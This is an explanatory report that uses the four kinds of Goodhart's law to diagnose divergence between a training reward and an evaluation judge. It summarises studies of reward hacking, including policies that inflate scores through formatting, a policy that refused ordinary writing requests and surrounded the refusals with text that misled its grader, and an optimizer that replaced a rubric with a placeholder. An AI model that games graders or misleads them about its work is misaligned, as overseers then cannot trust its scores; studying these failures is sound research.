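# Using the four kinds of Goodhart's law to diagnose divergence between a training reward and an evaluation judge

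## What are the training reward, the evaluation judge and the four kinds of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start optimizing for it. Developers of large language models often encounter this problem because they train a model to increase a numerical score, the training reward, and no score they can compute at scale perfectly measures the quality of an answer. Some developers therefore also grade the model's answers during training with an evaluation judge, which has no influence on what the model learns. The two scores may rise together for a while and then diverge, in which case the developers need to find out why.

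In the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, each with its own remedies. In a training run, the *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns a prompt into an answer. The *training reward* is the score that the policy is trained to increase, and papers often call it the proxy. The *evaluation judge* is the grader that developers use to check the policy but keep out of training, and papers call it the gold or reference judge. *True quality* is what the developers want from an answer, which neither the training reward nor the evaluation judge measures exactly.

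### From a score to a trained policy

Something has to turn an answer into a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that something is a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number *r*, and fit it to the choices. In the usual form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

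$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Fitting the reward model raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's reward.

Many developers now use a language model as the grader instead (an *LLM judge*), often together with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It asks for exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and further down for "informative and engaging language". A judge can count artifacts. What counts as engaging is much more open. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's mark $s_k$ is 1 for met and 0 for unmet, the reward is the share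 of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 scores 0.7. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative weights for faults, in which case an answer earns credit by avoiding the fault.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly, for example by running tests. All of these graders lose information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them as compressions of what people want, so very different answers can get the same score, and a flawed grader may score a valid proof and a fabricated one alike.

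The simplest use of a score needs no training at all. *Best-of-n* draws *n* answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. A widely used algorithm for this is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage", its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

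$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. A grader that overrated all four answers by 0.1 would produce the same advantages, so grading errors change the update only when they favour some answers in the group over others.

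Selection and training both carry the answers away from what the policy would have written at the start. *KL distance* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far. It is the average, over answers $y$ from the new policy $\pi$, of the log-ratio between the probability that the new policy gives the answer and the probability that the starting policy $\pi_0$ gives it:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

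Two identical policies have a KL distance of zero. For best-of-n, the distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 draws, a distance of only about 10.

Researchers often use KL distance as a proxy for *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard the procedure selects or trains answers for a high training reward. This works reasonably well within one method but is misleading across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Some changes to a policy also increase KL distance without changing the reward.

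Developers commonly penalize KL distance from a reference model during training to keep the policy close to that model. The reference need not be the starting policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run that set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured KL distance to zero, so measuring how far the policy has moved since the start of training requires keeping a copy of the original policy.

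### The second grader

Training calls the grader constantly, so cost limits which grader developers can use. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. The training judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, had to grade 16 answers for each prompt. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about twenty times as much, so they could afford to use it only occasionally. Every 20 training steps, they saved a copy of the policy (a *checkpoint*), had it answer a fixed set of prompts from outside the training data, and had both judges grade the answers.

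It is important that both judges score the same answers. A training log shows the reward on training prompts, so comparing it with a judge's score on other prompts mixes differences between the judges with differences between the prompts. A policy that had only failed to generalize would then look like one that had exploited its training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues have their training judge and their evaluation judge, a panel of three frontier models from different companies, score the same answers against the same rubric and add up the marks in the same way, so any remaining gap comes from how the judges apply the criteria.

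In both experiments the evaluation judge is a stronger grader but still makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used that model to label the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers against the small models and scored those answers with the large one. The gap between the graders in their experiment is therefore also the gap between the small model's scores and the truth. People training a model for use can't assume this, because their judge can be wrong.

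In this report, *divergence* means a change during training in the difference between the training reward and the evaluation judge's score. If the training reward goes from 40 to 55 while the judge's score goes from 30 to 38, the difference grows from 10 points to 17, so the divergence is 7 points. The original 10-point difference may exist only because the training grader is more lenient than the judge.

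The problem behind a divergence is usually called *reward hacking*, but definitions vary. Wang and colleagues use the term when a model's outputs score higher on the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimizing the proxy lower the expected true reward. Yang and colleagues use the term for a policy that learns to cater to the preferences of its training judge. All three definitions describe what has gone wrong without specifying the cause.

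### Goodhart's observation and the four mechanisms

In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The older sentence is more useful here because it is about a relationship between two quantities and what happens to that relationship under pressure, though it leaves open how the collapse happens.

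Garrabrant tried to fill that in, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made his answer more formal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, and so acts on a metric $M$ instead. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a threshold and admits only cases where $M$ exceeds it. In a training run, the developers are the regulator, the cases are answers, $M$ is the training reward and $G$ is true quality.

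*Regressional Goodhart* needs nothing more than noise. The model is

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

with the noise drawn from a normal distribution. Anyone who picks the cases with the highest $M$ picks cases where $G$ is high and also cases where the noise happened to be favourable, so among the chosen cases $G$ falls predictably short of $M$. This happens even if the noise averages out to zero over all cases, because the chosen ones are not a fair sample. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, offer a lopsided version that makes the effect easy to see. Let quality vary by about one point from case to case, and let the metric be quality plus or minus ten, on the toss of a coin. The top of the ranking then consists almost entirely of cases that won the toss.

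Garrabrant's running example is basketball. Height is correlated with skill and directly helps, but the best player he could name was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse. A team that chose players by height alone would get some who play worse than their height suggests. In grading, similar noise could come from a judge that marks the same borderline criterion as met on one reading and unmet on the next. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable because every inexact metric has it.

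The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ (2.72 metres). He grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, he needed leg braces to walk, and he would have struggled to play basketball at all. Noise is the wrong explanation for Wadlow. Among people of ordinary height, taller does tend to mean better at the game, and he stands outside the range in which that holds. This is *extremal Goodhart*, and Manheim and Garrabrant write one form of it as a relation that changes past a threshold $a$:

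$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Their physical example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit. They also describe a variant in which the world stays the same but the metric was too simple from the start. For example, a straight line fitted to a gentle curve works well enough until selection moves to where the curve bends. In either case, the problem may barely show in ordinary data. Garrabrant points out that extreme cases are rare, so the metric can fail badly on them and still correlate strongly with the goal over the whole population. A reward model that agrees well with people on everyday answers may therefore be unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and optimization will favor those answers if they score highly.

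For *causal Goodhart*, Garrabrant reverses the basketball example. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. Height is now the goal and basketball skill is the metric. Practice improves the person's skill but doesn't make them taller. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

In the simple model, the regulator intervenes in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene: a cause that the metric shares with the goal, a link in the chain from goal to metric, or the metric itself. A teacher who alters grades intervenes on the metric itself. The grades go up although nobody has learned anything, so they no longer measure learning. The intervention itself breaks the relationship between metric and goal, which can happen without any noise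 and even when the regulator understands the whole system correctly.

In 2017 Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI. In 2022 Gao and colleagues applied the four kinds to reward models and suggested answer length as an example. Suppose informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and training against it yields longer answers that contain no more information.

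In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent with its own goal knows which metric the regulator uses and arranges for high values of that metric to coincide with what the agent wants. For example, Garrabrant suggests that aspiring professional players might lie about their height because they know scouts look at it. According to Garrabrant, adversarial Goodhart is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

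Manheim and Garrabrant separate two situations. In one, the agent already has a different goal and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. In the other, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, which adds the metric to whatever the agent wanted before:

$$G_{\text{agent, after}} = G_{\text{agent, before}} + M_{\text{regulator}}$$

They call this the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The equation looks much like reinforcement learning, where developers reward a policy for a score in the hope that it will do the task. People disagree about whether learning to score well gives a policy a goal of its own.

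Adversarial Goodhart also differs from the other three kinds because it identifies who is responsible for the collapse, while they identify how it happens. An agent who games a metric has to do so by inflating noise, steering into an extreme region, or intervening on the metric directly, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that adversarial cases work through these mechanisms. A single divergence can therefore be both adversarial and one of the other kinds.

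The four kinds often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the kinds tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that someone who has dealt with the early kinds should not conclude that the problem is solved.

All these definitions begin with a mechanism and derive its effect on the metric and the goal. An engineer has to infer the mechanism from its effects, using a pair of scores for each checkpoint and a large set of answers. The noise, the threshold, the causal structure and $G$ can't be observed directly. Long answers, for example, have several possible explanations. Besides the causal one, Gao and colleagues give an extremal one, in which longer answers really were better throughout the reward model's training data and stop being better only beyond the lengths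 found there. A third is that the policy padded its answers because it had worked out what its grader rewards. All three would produce the same long answers and high training reward, so the engineer needs a further observation that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

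## What can a gap between two imperfect graders show?

The four kinds of Goodhart's law describe how a proxy diverges from a goal. A developer comparing a training reward with an evaluation judge has two proxies and can't observe the goal, so the definitions don't apply directly to the gap between the scores.

A little algebra shows what that gap contains. Let $Q$ be the true quality of an answer, $R$ its training reward and $J$ the judge's score, all on one scale. Each score is the quality plus that grader's error:

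$$R = Q + e_R, \qquad J = Q + e_J$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$R - J = e_R - e_J$$

Subtracting one grader's score from the other's cancels true quality, so the gap depends only on how their errors differ. An excellent answer and a terrible one have the same gap if each grader makes the same error on both. "Error" here means any difference between a score and true quality, including differences caused by random noise, a bias toward long answers or a lack of subject knowledge.

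Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Judges that apply the same rubric and add up the marks in the same way already share a scale. Otherwise, someone has to fit a conversion on separate data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) warns that turning scores into ranks does not by itself justify adding or subtracting them.

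### What selection does to each score

Suppose that the candidate answers to a prompt vary in quality with a variance of 1, that the training reward's error also has a variance of 1, and that quality is independent of both graders' errors. The variance of $R$ is then 2, and half of it comes from quality. If a developer selects answers for high $R$, the expected gain in true quality per unit of $R$ gained is

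$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Q,R)}{\text{Var}(R)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The judge's score rises by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(J,R)}{\text{Var}(R)} = \frac{1 + \text{Cov}(e_R, e_J)}{2}$$

These slopes are exact when the quantities follow a joint normal distribution. Otherwise, they give the best straight-line approximation. The covariance in the second formula measures how much the two graders tend to overrate the same answers. It doesn't affect which answers the developer selects, but it greatly affects how good those answers look.

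| Covariance of the errors | Rise in training reward | Rise in judge's score | Rise in true quality | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For example, keeping the best of 16 answers in this model raises $R$ by about 2.5 points and true quality by about 1.25. A judge whose errors are independent of the reward's also records a gain of 1.25. If the two sets of errors have a covariance of 0.6, the judge records a gain of 2. A developer would then see a smaller gap and might conclude that the training reward was more accurate, even though the answers are identical. If the covariance is negative, the judge understates the improvement and the gap exaggerates the problem.

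In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant recommends the arrangement in the first row of the table for regressional Goodhart. The developer optimizes one proxy and estimates the result with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first. Garrabrant compares this to setting aside some of the data for testing. The judge can still be wrong about individual answers, but on average its score rises by as much as quality does. The second proxy improves only the estimate, since the developer still chooses answers by $R$. Garrabrant thinks that is right when noise is the only problem, because the answer with the highest proxy value is still the best bet.

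Independence is also easy to lose. A developer who saves thirty checkpoints and releases the one with the highest score from the judge has selected for $J$, and therefore for favourable errors in $J$. Regrading that checkpoint on fresh prompts would remove the part of the error that came from a lucky set of prompts, but not any error that arises because the judge gives too much credit for the checkpoint's style.

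### Constant bias and changing bias

If a lenient training grader adds 10 points to every answer, the gap is 10 points wider at every checkpoint, but it changes between checkpoints by the same amount as it would without the bias. Yang and colleagues use this argument to interpret the two judges' scores in their rubric experiments. They treat divergence between the scores as a sign of reward hacking but draw no conclusion from the size of the gap, because a fixed bias can shift one judge's score curve up or down but can't make it fall while the other rises.

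The argument requires a bias that is constant in points, and a constant error rate doesn't guarantee that. If a judge misses 20% of the criteria that an answer meets and makes no other mistakes, its score rises from 32% to 48% as answers go from meeting 40% of their criteria to meeting 60%. Its error grows from 8 points to 12 even though its error rate hasn't changed, so a flawless training grader would appear to diverge from it by 4 points. Constant error rates can therefore widen a gap while both scores rise, but they can't make the scores move in opposite directions, provided that each grader is more likely to credit a criterion that the answer meets than one that it doesn't.

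Errors that depend on the style or content of the answer are more serious, because training changes the answers. Suppose a judge scores answers with headings too low, and the policy learns to use more headings while the content stays the same. The judge's average error then becomes more negative, so its score falls while the training reward rises. Quality hasn't changed, but the curves look the same as they would if the policy had been exploiting its training grader.

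Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy, so they made two more checks. They looked at which criteria the training judge had credited and the stronger judge had rejected, and at how the policy's answers had changed. Both checks suggested that the policy was relying on templates. The second is more persuasive, because the first still depends on the stronger judge's verdicts.

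### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Comparing the training reward with the evaluation judge can't reveal a mistake that both make, because the mistake creates no gap between their scores. If the judge's errors instead move in the opposite direction to the reward's, the gap is visible and someone may investigate it.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can recover this kind of error. Suppose two judges both give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6. A may be two points better, or both answers may deserve a 7, with both judges overrating A by one point and underrating B by one point. Either explanation produces the same four scores. In general, if a quantity averages zero over the candidate answers, adding it to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. A hundred more judges who agreed with the first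 two would not show which explanation is right, because disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that they don't share.

Evidence from tasks other than grading suggests that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. A stronger judge, the usual check on a policy, therefore makes fewer mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to share the ones it does make.

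Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors have equal variance, Afrin and Shihab's formula for averaging correlated errors implies that the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Forecasting and answering questions differ from grading, so neither figure estimates the covariance between a particular training reward and its judge, but both make zero covariance an optimistic assumption.

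### Shared doubt and shared rubrics

Graders can also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One judge, made strict to teach the policy to abstain, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, a Llama policy was tested on questions it had not seen in training, and it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before.

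A second judge would probably not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance compared four judges from four laboratories and found that, for each judge, at least two of the other three also rejected 76–88% of the correct answers it rejected. A judge that gives nothing for those answers and half a point for "I don't know" would have scored the refusals as an improvement. The usual totals also looked normal. Policies trained with these judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. However, the judges' policies concentrated their refusals in particular categories, which Yue and Vance could see because they had an answer key.

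A shared rubric can have the same effect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a training judge with an evaluation panel that used the same rubric, so neither score measured anything the rubric left out. Even when the policy was trained with a strong judge, graders who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, while graders without the rubric preferred the original.

### A judge that graded its own exploit

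Training and evaluation are most likely to share an error when they use the same grader. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case where this happened by accident. In one of the study's 16 runs, which compared four reward mixtures on each of four models, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and awarded 1 or 0. GPT-4o also graded the answers in the evaluation, which used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training.

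Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. By then, accuracy on HotpotQA had risen from about 30% to about 95%. Gains from misleading GPT-4o carried over very well to the held-out questions, which could show whether the policy's gains extended to new material but not whether GPT-4o was grading correctly.

Su became suspicious of the sudden jump and checked whether the answers contained the reference answer, using a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training:

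| Share of all answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o marked as correct | 5.3% | 31.3% |
| Contained the reference answer | 8.0% | 6.7% |

Judged accuracy had risen by 26 points, while the rough measure of true accuracy had fallen slightly. Of the answers GPT-4o marked correct after training, about 85% did not contain the reference answer. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table shows it is a share of all answers. Su does not explain why judged accuracy in this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, so it is unclear how large the inflation was at its peak.

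Random noise in the judge can't explain the result. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, it marked between 32% and 34% correct each time, and 95–97% of individual answers in the tests got the same grade in all five rounds. Averaging repeated grades would have produced the same inflated figure with more precision.

The trained policy's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than those of the other runs. To test the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to the untrained model's answers without changing their claims, and their judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o grades formatted answers more generously. The evidence would be stronger if Su had repeated the reference check on the reformatted answers, since GPT-4o may have corrected some of them while rewriting.

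Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and reports no further cases. But the new judge still grades both training and evaluation, so a shared error that grew more gradually would look like ordinary progress.

### A judge that taught the training judge

Using two models does not solve the problem if one of them learned from the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed Gao and colleagues in treating one grader's scores as the truth. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 example answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used these to train smaller Qwen3 models as training judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written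 reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to score accurately.

Most policies eventually scored close to the maximum with the judge that trained them. For policies trained by judges that scored immediately, the gold-standard judge's score eventually fell, as in earlier work on reward models. For policies trained by reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score rose along with the training score, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, so those runs succeeded by the standard the experiment had set.

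Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Throughout, they found that the policy had learned to refuse ordinary writing requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the grader into approving it. They had already written the gold-standard judge's instructions to guard against manipulative answers, and revising them several more times did not fix the problem.

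The policy also did well with a judge from outside the experiment. On creative-writing prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 scored it at 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The prompts came from a different source, and GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, so the weakness was not specific to one grading format. But GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, and a judge from another company might have been harder to mislead. Policies that started from two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

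Liu and colleagues also trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold-standard judge's reasoning to imitate. At 4 billion parameters, such a judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers almost as well as one that had been trained on its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, on a scale that corrects for chance). Policies trained with the judge that used reinforcement learning alone showed the usual divergence, with a high training reward and a poor score from the gold-standard judge, while policies trained with the other judge scored well with both.

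A plausible explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, which raises the covariance of their errors on the answers the policy later finds. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize that access to the reasoning makes a training judge more effective, and their results fit that too. In either case, agreement before training differed by less than a point and did not predict how differently the policies would turn out. The run with the wider gap was also safer in one respect, because its developers would have known to look for a problem.

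### Checking with evidence from outside the scores

Detecting a shared error requires some other measurement of quality. A natural choice is a third judge, $K = Q + \eta$, whose error $\eta$ is independent of the first two. The developer subtracts its score from each of the others and sees whether the remainders move together. Afrin and Shihab show that this overstates the problem:

$$\text{Cov}(R - K,\; J - K) = \text{Cov}(e_R, e_J) + \text{Var}(\eta)$$

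The third judge's noise enters both remainders, so it looks like an error that $R$ and $J$ share. If $R$ and $J$ have independent errors and the third judge's error has a variance of 0.6, the developer will estimate a covariance of 0.6 between the errors of $R$ and $J$.

Two outside measurements, $K_1$ and $K_2$, fix this if their errors are independent. Subtracting $K_1$ from $R$ and $K_2$ from $J$ puts different noise in each remainder, so the covariance of the remainders is $\text{Cov}(e_R, e_J)$. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the method recovered a true value of 0.625 to within 0.002. Two real held-out judges from different model families, however, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The correlation would have been positive if both judges had measured quality with independent noise, so the method's assumptions did not hold on the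 open-ended prompts.

Afrin and Shihab suggest choosing measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a language model. Su's search for the reference answer is a good example of an exact check. It can reject a correct answer that uses other words and accept a wrong one that mentions the reference in passing, but extra headings don't affect its result.

Where no exact check exists, developers usually turn to human labels, and often have only a few. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adjusted a code-quality judge's instructions until its scores exactly matched human scores on 12 of the 15 code directories (80%) in a tuning subset. With the same instructions, the judge matched the reference labels on 28 of the 54 directories (51.9%) in the full suite. If the full suite includes the tuning subset, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

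Some of that drop is regressional Goodhart from the judge's development, because choosing whichever of several sets of instructions best fits 15 labels partly selects for luck. The labels also changed. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A language model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their scores on average labelled the other 39, so the judge may sometimes have been right where the label was wrong. The result is good evidence that 80% was too optimistic, but weaker evidence about how often the judge agrees with people.

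Agreement with human labels is also a proxy that an optimizer can exploit. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, an automatic optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output and, without reporting an error, gave everything a 3 out of 5. Because the human scores clustered closer to 3 than the original judge's did, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric so far.

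Even a well-measured agreement rate applies only to the kind of answers it was measured on, and training is meant to produce different ones. A developer who relies on a judge throughout a run therefore needs human labels or exact checks for some answers from late checkpoints, including answers that both graders scored highly. Reviewing only the graders' disagreements would have missed most of the answers that misled GPT-4o in Su's run and gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though it is a sensible way to find one grader's mistakes.

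## What does it mean when the gap widens but the judge's score keeps rising?

In many runs both scores rise, but the training reward rises faster. Noise in the reward alone can cause this, so the pattern suggests regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four kinds. The answers are still getting better, though by less than the training reward indicates.

Gao and colleagues derive how much less. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality and $Z$ the error in its training reward, so that the reward is $\hat{X} = X + Z$. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with reward $\hat{x}$ is

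$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the same slope as in the earlier example of selecting answers, where both variances were 1 and the slope was one half.

Suppose both means are zero, $\text{Var}(X) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(Z) = 0.5$. The slope is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so an answer with a reward of 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a reward of 6 has an expected quality of 4. The gap doubles from 1 to 2, but a developer who stopped at 3 because of the gap would have missed two points of expected quality. Gaining those points by selection alone would take many more samples, because in this model about one answer in 140 has a reward above 3, and about one in two million has a reward above 6.

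The formula also predicts the judge's score if the judge's errors average zero and are independent of both quality and the reward's errors. It holds for reinforcement learning if training makes high-reward answers more likely without favouring any answer over another with the same reward.

If this kind of noise is the only problem, a plot of the judge's score against the training reward should show a rising straight line with a slope below 1. Gao and colleagues point out that such a line can never turn down. In their experiments the judge's score did turn down, so noise of this kind cannot have been the only problem.

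### Is this really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online response to Garrabrant's essay, argues that the regressional kind doesn't belong in the taxonomy. If taller basketball players are better on average all the way up to seven feet, selecting on height doesn't make it a worse guide to skill. Any error that remains is expected, because height was an imperfect measure to begin with.

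This is right about the slope, which stays at two thirds however high the reward goes, but the correlation between reward and quality falls as selection gets stronger. In the example above, it is 0.82 over all answers but only about 0.40 among the 1% with the highest rewards, because those answers have similar rewards while the uncertainty about an answer's quality at a given reward is just as large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors the correlation approaches zero very slowly as selection gets stronger. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the effect benign when quality keeps rising anyway.

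The response mentions the falling correlation but doubts that Garrabrant meant it. It also concedes that people may underestimate how far the extremes of two well-correlated quantities diverge, and that a definition based on this surprise could be sensible.

The objection is reasonable when deciding whether to stop training, since nothing has gone wrong. But reporting the rise in training reward as the model's improvement would still overstate that improvement by half in the example. The category is also a useful baseline, because every inexact reward has some noise, and any other diagnosis needs evidence of something noise would not produce.

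### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well the regressional account fits reward models with noise added on purpose. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a pool of about 112,000 comparisons, and flipped a different share of the labels for each. A flipped label marks the worse answer as the winner. Each reward model then served in turn as the evaluation judge, with its scores treated as the truth, while the other nine served as training rewards. This gave 90 pairs.

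For each pair, Wen and colleagues measured the training reward's accuracy, meaning how often it agreed with the judge about which of two answers was better. They also optimized a policy against the training reward and divided its gain in the judge's score by the gain from optimizing the judge's score directly. They call this ratio an estimate of "regret", but higher is better, and a value of 1 means that optimizing the training reward raised the judge's score as much as optimizing that score directly did.

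They optimized by keeping the best of up to 1,280 answers (best-of-n) and by training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. The reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, so a straight line in accuracy would account for about 57% and 41% of the variation in outcomes, respectively. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

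Regressional Goodhart alone would not allow that much variety. If quality and noise are both normal, accuracy and the slope in Gao and colleagues' formula depend only on the ratio of the two variances, so each accuracy goes with exactly one slope. Wen and colleagues computed the relation numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

$$\text{slope} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

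| Accuracy | Expected rise in the judge's score per point of reward |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

The reward in the earlier example, with its slope of two thirds, would be higher for the better of two answers about 80% of the time. A third of every gain in that reward would still be noise, even though 80% sounds respectable for a reward model.

The measured best-of-n results included outliers far from this curve. When the judge was the reward model trained without flipped labels, its scores hardly fell as optimization continued, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the regressional effect dominated. Scores from the judge trained with 15% of its labels flipped fell noticeably for nearly all the training rewards, including some about as accurate as those tested with the first judge. Wen and colleagues attribute this decline to other kinds of Goodhart's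 law. Part of it may also come from the second judge's own errors, since that judge was trained on bad labels.

How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which answers were used to measure it. The best test pairs for best-of-n were those whose preferred answer ranked in the middle, while for PPO, which optimized harder, they were those whose preferred answer ranked near the top. Accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, but as optimization gets stronger, the outcome depends more on how well the reward judges the few answers it scores highest.

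### When noise alone stops the improvement

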